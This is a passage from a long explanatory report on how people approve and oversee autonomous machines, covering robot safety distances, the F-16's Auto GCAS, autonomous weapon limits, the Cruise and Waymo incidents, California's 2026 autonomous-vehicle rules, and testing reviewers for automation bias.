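| Robot's movement before braking | 10 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Stopping distance | 10 cm | 0.6 cm |
| Reach into the sensor's field | 20 cm | 20 cm |
| Measurement error | 7 cm | 7 cm |
| Protective distance | 95 cm | 54 cm |

The earlier example assumed that a hand 40 centimetres from the arm stayed still. Because hands move, this calculation implies that the arm should have started to stop when the hand was 95 centimetres away. When the arm is at full speed, the person's movement is the largest part of that distance. Slowing the arm helps mainly by shortening the time in which the person can move.

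The factory also approves the assumed walking pace. Someone running at 3 m/s could cover 90 centimetres in the 0.3 seconds the arm needs to stop, and so reach it while it is still moving. Where people might run, the factory needs a longer distance or a fence.

### An aircraft that pulls up by itself

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is among the best-documented cases of people approving a limit that a machine then enforces. It is meant to prevent crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground, often because the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to these crashes.

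The system works much like Simplex, with the pilot as the capable controller:

1. It takes the aircraft's position and motion from the navigation equipment.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery, which on the F-16 means rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5 g.
3. It compares that path, with a safety margin, against a digital map of the terrain.
4. It leaves the pilot alone for as long as the recovery path clears the ground.
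5. When the recovery path no longer clears the ground and its margin, it carries out the recovery.
6. Once the aircraft will clear the terrain, it returns control to the pilot.

Fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, so pulling up earlier, though it might seem safer, would interfere with their flying. The designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions", the system's purpose, last. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance, and that one pilot thought a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

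In a 1995 study of how late an automatic recovery should start, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery themselves when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, because an alert pilot would already have acted by then. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 310 metres in that time. A surprised driver takes about that long just to press the brake, so a warning would come too late for many people, and the system has to act by itself.

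A training flight over Arizona in May 2016 shows why the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) must also act without consent. A student pilot passed out in a turn of more than 8 g, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 (a drop of some 2,700 metres) in less than ten seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, radioed the student three times to recover. Auto GCAS acted at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had recognised the danger and given the right order, but the student was unconscious and nobody else could carry it out.

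Pilots can interrupt a recovery, start one themselves, choose a smaller safety margin for low flying or turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues note that being able to turn it off helped pilots trust the system. The system also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and when equipment it depends on has failed. Whoever approved these limits had to accept in advance that the system would not protect pilots at those times.

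The Air Force Research Laboratory tested the system on 103 flights, with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures, according to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*. The system entered service in late 2014. In undated counts since then, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. In 2016, the Air Force expected it to save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service. The system is also on the F-35, and the US Navy plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

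Both counts come from organisations that developed the system. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of crashes the system failed to prevent. Still, in a case like the Arizona save, there is little doubt that there would otherwise have been a crash.

Auto GCAS has advantages that other machines lack. The ground does not move, the map is available beforehand, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. Avoiding collisions between aircraft requires a separate system with nine possible manoeuvres instead of one.

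### Limits on autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Its user approves a description of the target and some limits, but does not choose the particular object the weapon will hit, or the exact time and place. People disagree about whether this kind of approval can ever be enough.

The International Committee of the Red Cross set out its answer in *ICRC Position on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021). It called for new legally binding rules that would prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot adequately understand and predict, and weapons designed or used to attack people. For the rest, it proposed four kinds of limit:

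- targets, for example only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks
- duration, area and scale of use
- situations, for example only places where there are no civilians
- human supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off in time

The limits on duration and area follow from how quickly a commander's knowledge goes out of date. Suppose, with invented figures, that civilian vehicles that the weapon would mistake for its target appear at random at an average rate of one per 50 square kilometres per hour. A weapon that searches 10 square kilometres for half an hour has about a 10 per cent chance of meeting one. A weapon that searches 100 square kilometres for six hours would meet 12 on average. Both weapons use the same software and target description, but only the first weapon's commander can predict with some confidence what it will find.

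The United States regulates these weapons through a defence department policy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It neither requires a person to approve each attack nor prohibits weapons that attack people. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though exceptions include some defences against fast attacks.

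Both positions hold that a person should limit how long and over what area the weapon can act alone, but they differ over who sets those limits and whether anyone can waive them. Critics of the directive object that "appropriate" can mean almost anything, that the deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need, and that a later government can rewrite the policy. Opponents of the Red Cross proposal argue that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons, that greater precision could spare civilians, and that a ban would bind only the states that obeyed it. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because a drone that requires approval to attack may need only a software change to attack without it.

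Under either position, a weapon can still misidentify its target, because a limit on targets depends on the sensors and software that classify them. A missile-defence system comes close to meeting the Red Cross's limits, because it fires at objects, for a short time and over a small area. Yet in the first Patriot shootdown, the software misclassified a friendly aircraft as a missile.

On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to hold further talks to develop rules within two years. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The agreement doesn't settle whether the rules will be binding. The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes the result as a first step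 towards an agreement, while ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) says the effort has stalled. Until there is a text, the government and commander using a weapon choose its limits.

### What measurable limits leave out

A monitor can enforce limits only on what the machine can measure. A robot arm can hand a patient the wrong medicine while staying within every limit on speed, force and distance. Adding sensors would let the monitor prevent some other mistakes, such as handing over a cup that is too hot, but no sensor will establish whether the people in a room mind a robot filming them.

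An envelope may need to limit where and for how long the machine stops, as well as how it moves. The harm a stopped machine can do is easy to overlook because standing still satisfies most limits. A robot can park in front of a fire exit for an entire shift without exceeding a speed limit. During the San Francisco blackout, a stationary Waymo car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

Limits can be too loose to prevent bad choices or so tight that they stop useful work. In the factory example, an arm running at full speed would keep stopping because a worker sits 80 centimetres away. At a quarter of that speed it could keep working, but its movements would take four times as long. A manager under pressure to meet a target may then move the sensor or switch off the monitor, much as the designers of Auto GCAS feared that pilots would switch off that system.

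The acceptable number of false alarms depends on their consequences. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS, which should hardly ever act unnecessarily, with lift doors, which should reopen at the slightest doubt because a passenger loses only a few seconds. Designers who copy a threshold from one machine to another can therefore set it badly wrong.

Limits can also conflict. A robot that must stay in its aisle and keep half a metre from people cannot obey both limits if people approach from both ends. Somebody has to decide in advance which limit takes priority, as the developers of Auto GCAS did when they ranked their three requirements.

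### When the default action injures someone

Every envelope relies on a default response for when the machine reaches a limit or something goes wrong. The Simplex guarantee holds only if this response is safe. But stopping at once can topple a balancing robot, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that it can also be dangerous when a robot is carrying a load or supporting a person.

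Pulling over can be dangerous too. On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

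The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash for Cruise's investigation, which the company published in January 2024. The software wrongly classified the collision as an impact on the side of the car. It was programmed to respond by moving out of traffic, which is sensible after a minor bump. One of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software did not track her after the impact.

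The car was moving slowly and doing what its designers had approved, so a limit on its speed would not have helped much. The approved response was right for one kind of collision, and the designers relied on the software to recognise which kind had happened. A better rule would use the response that does least harm if the software classifies the collision wrongly. That response is to stay still, because a car that stops after a minor bump blocks a lane until somebody checks on it, but one that drives off after hitting a pedestrian may kill them. Cruise later recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after more kinds of collision.

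A driver would very probably have got out to look. A person should have been involved before the car moved again, since the car was stationary and could have waited while a remote assistant checked the cameras.

### Proposals for governing robots as they run

Some researchers want to extend runtime monitors from physical limits to rules about what a robot may do, where and with whose permission. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate layer of software between the model that plans a robot's tasks and the robot itself. Each skill, such as grasping, comes with a description of its risks, the permissions it needs and how to undo it. When the model requests a skill, the layer can allow, modify or deny the request, or pass it to a person. It then monitors the robot and can pause it or return it to a safe position.

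Suppose a robot has to fetch an object from a room that people are using. The layer lets it drive there and find the object but reduces the speed and force of its grasp. If someone comes too close, the robot pauses and a person takes over supervision until the way is clear.

The tests were all in simulation, with a robot arm on a mobile base. The proposed layer stopped 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions before they began, as did two imitations of existing safety filters, which check a request only at the start. Those filters missed every violation that arose once the robot was moving, while the layer detected 61.3 per cent. It detected only 24.8 per cent of violations in which a person came too close, which would be far too few for a robot that works among people.

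Even these figures are weak evidence about real robots. The researchers set the simulated monitor's chance of noticing a violation, at 60 per cent on average, so the result of 61.3 per cent mostly reproduces their own assumption. The experiment does support watching a robot after it starts, since a check at the start cannot detect someone who walks in later. The researchers leave trials on a physical robot to future work.

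*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes an untested framework with a similar check before each task and a six-level trustworthiness scale. It assigns fast hazards such as collisions and falls to automatic protection on the machine, and leaves ambiguous cases, permissions and serious decisions to people when there is enough time. Of the 2026 work described here, only Guardrails ran on a full-size machine, and it enforced a few physical limits. A company that offers "runtime governance" for robots should be able to say which of its rules have stopped a real robot.

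### How an envelope fares in the test

The person who approves the limits has plenty of time to decide. The decision depends mostly on engineering measurements, such as stopping distances with a full load, sensor errors and the overshoot in tests, so a shift supervisor may need an engineer's help to judge them. The approver can foresee what the machine will not do more easily than what it will do. Knowing what it will not do is enough if every serious harm falls outside the limits and the default action is safe, but the Cruise crash shows how easily a default action can turn out to be unsafe.

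Before the machine starts, the person can easily refuse by tightening a limit or withholding approval. Afterwards, refusing usually takes a stop button or a change to the settings. The monitor's records can show when a change is due. If a robot that used to brake for people twice a day now does so 50 times, it may still be within every limit, but conditions in the aisle are no longer what the supervisor had in mind.

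## Approving control software and standing rules before use

Software controls how a machine moves within its envelope. Somebody has to approve that software before the machine starts work, and a single approval can cover thousands of vehicles for years.

Engineers may call this approving a policy, but "policy" has two meanings. It can mean a standing rule, which a person approves once and the machine applies to every later case that fits it. Waymo's cars follow such a rule when they treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In machine learning, a policy is a learned controller. Anyone can read a standing rule, but a learned controller consists of millions or billions of numbers. A reviewer can learn almost nothing about how a car will move from reading them, and so has to rely on tests.

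### Reading a rule and testing a controller

A company might propose the rule "stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, and stay stopped until the lights go off". A reviewer can work out what the car should do in school bus encounters that nobody has tested, and can look for gaps by imagining cases such as a bus that has broken down with its lights on or a police officer waving traffic past. The reviewer can use arithmetic to find gaps that appear only in a large fleet, such as the queue of confirmation requests in the San Francisco blackout.

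A rule against passing stopped school buses works only if the car recognises the bus. If the software misses one stopped bus in 500, and the fleet meets 1,000 of them on a school day, its cars will pass about two a day however well the rule is written. Reviewers can learn that failure rate only from tests, which let them predict how often a learned controller will fail in similar conditions, but not which bus it will pass.

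| | Standing rule | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer examines | The wording and the cases it covers | Results from roads, test tracks and simulation |
| What the reviewer can foresee | The intended action in any case the rule describes | The success rate in conditions like those of the tests |
| What can still go wrong | The machine fails to recognise the case, or a rule that suits one machine fails for a fleet | A rare or new condition produces a movement nobody has seen |
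| What a small change affects | The cases named in the wording | Possibly any behaviour, so earlier tests lose some of their value |

Most automated vehicles combine rules, ordinary code and learned models, and even readable code can surprise its reviewers. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign in California. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), federal investigators traced the crash to a diagnostic function that could treat a harmless rounding difference as an error in the car's position. The car crashed within 2.5 seconds of the driving system shutting down, slightly less than the average takeover time in the experiments described earlier.

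### California's three permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026. A company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply for commercial deployment, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The table shows the main steps for driverless vehicles, taken from the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

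| Permit | Person responsible during the drive | Public-road miles a car needs first | Public-road miles a heavy lorry needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A test driver who can take over immediately | None, but the company must test under controlled conditions | None, but the company must test under controlled conditions |
| Driverless testing | Nobody in the driver's seat; remote staff on call | 50,000 with a test driver | 500,000 with a test driver |
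| Deployment | Nobody in the driver's seat; remote staff on call | A further 50,000 without a driver | A further 500,000 without a driver |

The miles must cover the whole operational design domain the company wants the permit for. Lorry companies may drive up to 400,000 of each 500,000 miles outside California. A vehicle with a top speed of 20 to 25 mph needs only 10,000 miles at each step.

The test driver has the same standby job that failed in Tempe. The rules require a clean driving record, training in defensive driving and knowledge of the system's limits. They do not require a camera that checks the driver's attention, and they limit working hours only for lorry drivers. A company could therefore follow the rules and still repeat much of what went wrong at Uber.

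The DMV approves deployment once the application is complete and the department is satisfied, based on the company's testing, that the system does not pose "an unreasonable risk", a term with no numerical definition. A testing permit lasts two years, but a deployment permit has no expiry date.

### What the safety case contains

At each stage, the company submits a description of its safety case, a structured argument that its engineering has made the risk acceptable. The description covers mechanical and electronic faults, mistakes the system can make when nothing is broken, cyber-attacks, day-to-day operation, and risks specific to machine learning.

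For driverless vehicles, it must also cover remote assistance: what triggers a request, how long staff take to respond, what they can see, and the average and maximum latencies between the vehicle and the assistant. The company has to describe how it tested whether the service copes with these delays. This is more than most companies disclosed to Senator Markey. But the rule does not specify one-way or round-trip latency and sets no upper limit, so a reviewer has to ask which one the company measured and decide whether the delay is acceptable.

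The reviewer sees a summary of the evidence. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department wants to know how the evidence supports the argument, but does not require all the evidence because it may be technical and voluminous. It adds that no single safety standard covers automated driving, so each company sets out the standards and methods it used. The department can request more information and consult outside experts, but otherwise it judges the applicant's tests from the applicant's own account.

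Companies must also certify that their vehicles obey traffic law "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of occupants or other people. The exception is sensible, because a car may need to cross a solid line to avoid a cyclist. But it lets the software decide when to break a rule, and the reviewer cannot list those occasions in advance.

### Changes that need fresh approval

A company with a deployment permit must apply again before it makes any of seven changes:

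- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 mph above the approved one
- a new geographical area
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on bad weather
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

The application needs an updated safety case, which can use data from simulation and road driving. For an ordinary car, it also needs at least 25,000 more test miles.

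Software updates are not on the list, so a company could replace the driving model in every car overnight without applying again if it changed none of the seven items. It could also raise the top speed from 45 to 60 mph (72 to 97 km/h), because the increase is exactly 15 mph. At the braking rate used earlier, that would lengthen the stopping distance from about 34 metres to 60. Either change could alter a careful reviewer's answer, which was the test for reapproving the warehouse robot's plan.

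There is good reason to let companies update software without waiting, because the DMV has 30 business days just to tell a company whether its application is complete, and a known fault could hurt somebody in that time. The rules require companies to certify that they will update their software when safety or a change in traffic law makes it necessary. But an update that fixes one fault can introduce another, and the state has no chance to refuse the update beforehand.

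### Restricting a permit after approval

Under California's 2018 rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. In August 2023, after Cruise's cars had blocked emergency workers and one had collided with a fire engine, the DMV negotiated with Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily because the department had no power to order the cut, according to the California State Assembly. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permit after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian that October.

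The 2026 rules add intermediate steps that let the department cut the size of a fleet, confine it to certain areas, roads, weather or hours, or require a person in the car. The department can impose these restrictions immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. It can also suspend, without the usual 30 days' notice, vehicles under an open federal recall of their driving software.

Emergency officials can now mark an area as closed, and companies must then direct their whole fleets within two minutes to leave or avoid it. The official approves a simple standing rule, knowing it will keep cars away from a fire, and doesn't have to judge each car's route. Companies must also answer emergency calls within 30 seconds, far faster than Waymo did during the blackout.

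The DMV needs to know what is happening on the road to use its powers well. The Assembly's overview cites the blackout as a case where the department learned about stopped vehicles only from social media and the news. Companies now have to report "vehicle immobilizations" every month, but the definition covers only vehicles that somebody has to collect or drive away. Most of the cars that stopped during the blackout eventually drove on by themselves, so Waymo would have had to report at most about 60 of the 1,593 long stops.

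### UN and British rules

In countries that use UN vehicle regulations, an authority approves a type of vehicle or system before the manufacturer sells it. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that drive a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It initially limited them to 60 km/h, but since January 2023 it has allowed speeds up to 130 km/h and lane changes. It requires the system to avoid collisions that a skilled and attentive driver could avoid, for example when another car cuts in. This gives reviewers a more definite standard than "unreasonable risk", though for a much narrower driving task. A broader UN regulation on automated driving was due for a vote in June 2026, and its draft combines a safety case with audits, tests and monitoring of vehicles in use.

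UN rules also differ from California's on updates. Under Regulation No. 156, a manufacturer must check whether each software update affects an approved system and go back to the authority if it does. A new driving model could therefore need approval even if the car kept to the same roads, hours and speed.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so it is not yet clear how reviewers will apply that standard to a robotaxi.

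### What a record without deaths can establish

All these standards depend on evidence that serious harm is rare, and rare events take a long time to measure. If deaths occur independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). A record without a death rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate for which that chance is below 5 per cent. Solving e^(−*rn*) = 0.05 gives *rn* = ln 20, or about 3, so the upper bound is:

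*r* ≤ 3/*n*

US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The research organisation RAND later used this rate to calculate that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its own rate is no higher. If deaths occur, the upper bound on the fleet's death rate rises and it has to drive further.

| Deaths in the record | Miles needed for the upper bound to match 1.09 per 100 million | Time at 2 million miles a week |
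|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 2.6 years |
| 1 | 435 million | 4.2 years |
| 2 | 578 million | 5.5 years |

The 50,000 miles California requires are far too few to show whether a car's death rate is as low as that of human drivers. Even if no one dies, they show only that the rate is below about 6,000 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 5,500 times the rate for human drivers. The requirement can still catch gross faults, such as a car that often brakes for shadows.

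Large fleets are now reaching the necessary distance. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document in which NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation, reports that Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about 2 million a week that October. At that pace it would reach 275 million in early 2027, but it may already have done so because the fleet has roughly doubled since. The Assembly's overview counts two deaths and 218 injury crashes in reports to NHTSA from all automated-vehicle companies since 2021, and does not assign blame.

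A large total of miles can still mislead. The US average includes country roads, motorways and drunk drivers, while robotaxis work mostly in cities, so a fair comparison needs human drivers on the same streets. The miles also come from many versions of the software. If a company replaces its driving model every four weeks and its fleet covers 2 million miles a week, each version drives 8 million miles. Even if there are no deaths in those miles, the upper bound on that version's death rate is 37.5 per 100 million miles, about 34 times the human rate. A reviewer who credits the new version with the old one's record has to assume that the update made nothing important worse.

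### Using smaller crashes and simulation

Reviewers therefore also study events that happen more often. If human drivers have a certain kind of crash once in a million miles, 3 million miles without one is good evidence that a fleet's rate is no higher. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week covers that distance in about ten days. California also collects reports of hard braking and of system failures during testing. Companies must report a system failure even if their simulation predicts no crash would have followed.

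Less serious incidents provide details that a count of deaths leaves out. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old girl who ran into the road from behind a parked SUV. Waymo reported that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 (27 to under 10 km/h) before it hit her (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). A reviewer can use that record to ask whether the car should have been going more slowly outside a school.

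Small crashes and fatal ones may have different causes, so a drop in small crashes does not necessarily mean fewer deaths. Braking too readily, for example, may lead to many rear-end bumps but few serious injuries. A car that drives past stopped school buses may eventually hit a child, even if it has never crashed before.

Engineers can simulate that child thousands of times, at different speeds and distances, without endangering anyone. They can also replay a real failure with the new software. The results depend on how well the simulated cameras, vehicles and people match real ones, and a simulation contains only hazards that somebody thought to include or that software generated from existing data. Software that correctly passes a million simulated school buses may therefore still make mistakes with real ones.

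### Waymo's school bus recall

On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was letting pupils off, then drove round the front of it and past its extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The agency recorded no crash or injury, but said similar incidents had very probably happened before, given how far the fleet drove.

Waymo had to find and correct the fault while its cars kept driving. Officials in Texas counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, and the Austin school district reported that five of them happened in November, after a first software update. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools when pupils were arriving or leaving, but Shepardson reports that Waymo refused. This simple standing rule would have removed most of the danger, whether or not the software could recognise a bus.

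Waymo finished installing a further fix in November, so the corrected software was already in use when the company filed a formal recall in December. No car had to go to a garage for the fix. The recall covered 3,067 cars, according to Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*.

The violations continued in January, when the Austin car that received a wrong answer from a remote assistant passed the bus. The NTSB knew of another case there two days later. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate. Coglianese reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete.

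That finding does not prove that the update was useless. Suppose the agency's count covered 12 school weeks before the update and 36 after it. If the update halved the weekly number of violations, 60 per cent of them would still fall in the later period. Violations per stopped bus the cars met would be a better measure, but the agency has not published the total number of incidents. As evidence of more recent improvement, Waymo says there have been no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Citations are a weak measure because they depend on a police officer or a camera recording the violation.

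Even on the favourable reading, the fix did less than a reviewer would have expected. Under the mileage formula, Waymo would need about 3,000 consecutive encounters without a violation to establish the stronger claim that its cars pass fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000. The cars would have to be running the new software, and the encounters would have to include buses seen from side streets, in traffic and in poor light. The tests also have to include the remote assistant wherever one can affect the result.

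### Checking and reversing an update

A robot's owner faces the same problem when a supplier sends a new version of a skill such as grasping. The new version may grasp better on average but need more force, or ignore a stop command halfway through a movement. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, propose that each new version pass through several stages before it replaces the old one:

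1. Software checks that the rest of the robot can still call the skill, that existing safety rules still cover it, that its behaviour has not become unsafe, and that the robot can still stop and recover.
2. The new version runs in an isolated test environment.
3. It runs in "shadow" alongside the old version, calculating what it would do while the old version controls the robot.
4. It takes control only if it meets a set threshold.
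5. Monitoring continues, and the robot returns to the old version if performance drifts.

The researchers tested this on a simulated robot arm over six rounds of updates, repeated with 15 random starting points. Installing every update immediately gave a task success rate of 72.9 per cent, but by the last round 60 per cent of activations were unsafe. With the checks, success was 67.4 per cent and no activation was unsafe. Running the updates in shadow revealed 40 per cent of the faults that the isolated tests had missed.

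None of this involved a physical robot, and the researchers chose the kinds of fault that their checks had to find. There were no unsafe activations, but even if all 90 combinations of round and starting point were independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent under the formula used for deaths. Task success also fell by 5.5 percentage points, and a company under pressure to improve performance may loosen the checks to recover that loss.

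Returning to the old version worked in 79.8 per cent of the cases where performance drifted after activation, but even a successful return doesn't undo physical damage. Shadow running can't show the consequences of the new version's choices, because the old version still controls the machine. If the new version would have turned left and the old version turns right, the cameras record only what happens after the right turn.

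The approach would still suit a fleet of cars. A company could run an update in shadow mode past several thousand stopped school buses, look at every case where it would have moved off, and then release it to a few cars before the rest. The reviewer would approve the stages and thresholds in advance, including the result that would trigger a return to the old version across the fleet. If the old version has the fault that prompted the update, going back does not fix the problem, so the cars need a restriction such as staying away from schools.

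### How far a reviewer can exercise judgment

Reviewers of software and standing rules have more time than anyone else who approves a machine's actions. They can take months, repeat tests and consult experts. They can also block deployment by withholding a permit, or restrict the permit afterwards. For most software updates in California, though, only the company's own staff can block the update before release, and they may have a launch date to meet.

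A reviewer who sees only a description of a safety case can judge whether its argument is coherent. To check the argument, the reviewer also needs the failures behind the averages, the software version that produced each result, and the conditions that the tests left out. Without these, the reviewer is mainly approving the company's judgment.

The third question of the test, whether the person can foresee what will follow, separates standing rules from learned controllers. With a clear rule, reviewers can foresee the intended action, and tests can measure how reliably the machine recognises the cases the rule covers. With a learned controller, reviewers can foresee a failure rate across a class of situations, but not what will happen at a particular bus. They can still judge whether that rate is acceptable and which places and times to exclude, but to do so they have to write down the rate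 they are accepting. If a car misses one stopped bus in 5,000, approving it means accepting a risk to children that the word "safe" on a permit does not disclose.

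## Testing whether approval involves real judgment

A person whose role passes the four-part test has a chance to use judgment, but may still approve everything out of habit. Considered and habitual approvals look the same in a company's records. They lead to different results only when a request should be refused, so a test of judgment has to include such requests.

### Why people accept a machine's recommendation

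Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on the machine's wrong advice. The Patriot crew made an error of commission when they fired at the Tornado.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found automation bias in novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. They also found that complacency, the drop in vigilance that investigators blamed in Tempe, occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, and that practice alone does not cure it. They argued that attention plays a central part in both problems.

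If teams share the bias, a second reviewer may add less protection than a manager expects. Suppose one reviewer misses 40 per cent of bad requests. Two such reviewers, judging independently, would both miss only 16 per cent. But if the second trusts the first and the machine, the pair still misses 40 per cent.

Some later evidence is more encouraging about experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs and gave them tasks they had no stake or expertise in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies in which experts did something close to their real work found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no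 incentive to check the advice properly.

This casts more doubt on the size of the bias among experts than on its existence. Remote assistants have expert training, but when a long queue builds up, they work much as the online workers did, getting through many small tasks as fast as possible.

People are also less likely to disagree when disagreeing takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. An approval screen on which "yes" takes one click and "no" opens a form therefore makes people more likely to approve.

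Experiments conflict on whether time pressure increases reliance on automation, although in theory it should, because a hurried person has less capacity for checking. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites one experiment in which people under time pressure relied on automation more and another in which they relied on it less. The study suggests that the effect depends on the task.

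*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) has a good design for studying fast decisions. It compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public on a task similar to the Patriot crews'. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, each person identifies ten partly or fully hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. A control group gets no advice. The other eight groups get advice that is either right or wrong, from a source described as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

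The control group matters because people also make mistakes without advice. In an invented example, if people identify 70 per cent of aircraft correctly on their own and 50 per cent with wrong advice, the advice has lowered their accuracy by 20 percentage points. Comparing how people respond to the AI and to the human analyst shows whether they defer to machines in particular or to any adviser.

A company cannot predict from any of this how its own staff will perform. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so a company has to measure the bias in the job itself.

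### A test with known bad requests

The following procedure is for remote assistants who answer a machine's questions, but a company can adapt it to other roles.

1. Collect requests that have a known right answer, including some that staff should refuse. Past incidents and near misses are the best source.
2. Mix them into ordinary work. Tell staff that tests happen, but not when or which requests they are.
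3. Run the test at quiet and busy times, and near the beginning and end of shifts.
4. Record each answer, how long it took and which camera views the person opened.
5. Follow every refusal through to what the machine did next.
6. Count the refusals of good and bad requests separately.

No real vehicle should act on the answer to a test request, so the request has to come from a recording or a simulation. Test requests take up staff time, so the company should suspend them when real vehicles are waiting.

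Pairs of nearly identical requests are especially useful. One might show a stopped school bus with its stop arms out, while the other shows the same bus with its arms folded in. A person who gives the same answer to both either hasn't seen the arms or doesn't know that they determine the right answer. The test also needs harmless requests that look alarming, because otherwise staff could score well by refusing anything unusual.

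Staff may learn to recognise the tests, perhaps because the recorded images are slightly sharper than live ones. The company can check for this by asking them afterwards to pick out the test requests. If they do much better than chance, the test results probably overstate how well they judge live requests.

To measure how much the machine's advice influences people, the company can ask them for an answer twice, before and after showing the recommendation. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a measure that Goddard and colleagues proposed in 2012. The measure is how often a person starts with the right answer and changes it after seeing wrong advice. Answering first may make people more careful than usual, so the company should use this method for only some requests.

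Decision times help explain the results. If a person needs at least five seconds to read the question and look at the cameras, a series of one-second approvals is strong evidence that they are approving out of habit. Longer times are weaker evidence that the person thought about the decision, because they may have been looking at something else.

A refusal also has to stop the action. Suppose staff refuse 12 of 20 bad requests, but the software sends 3 of those 12 to a second person, who approves them. The staff caught 60 per cent of the bad requests, but the system stopped only 9, or 45 per cent.

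Testing people in other roles requires different planted faults. A company can test a safety driver on a closed track by having the software ignore a soft dummy, with an independent brake as backup. It can test a plan reviewer by submitting a route through a closed aisle, and a software reviewer by submitting a safety case that omits an important test.

### What 1,000 requests can reveal

Suppose a company tests three reviewers with 1,000 requests each, of which 20 should be refused. The first approves everything. The second refuses 61 requests at random. The third looks at each request and also refuses 61.

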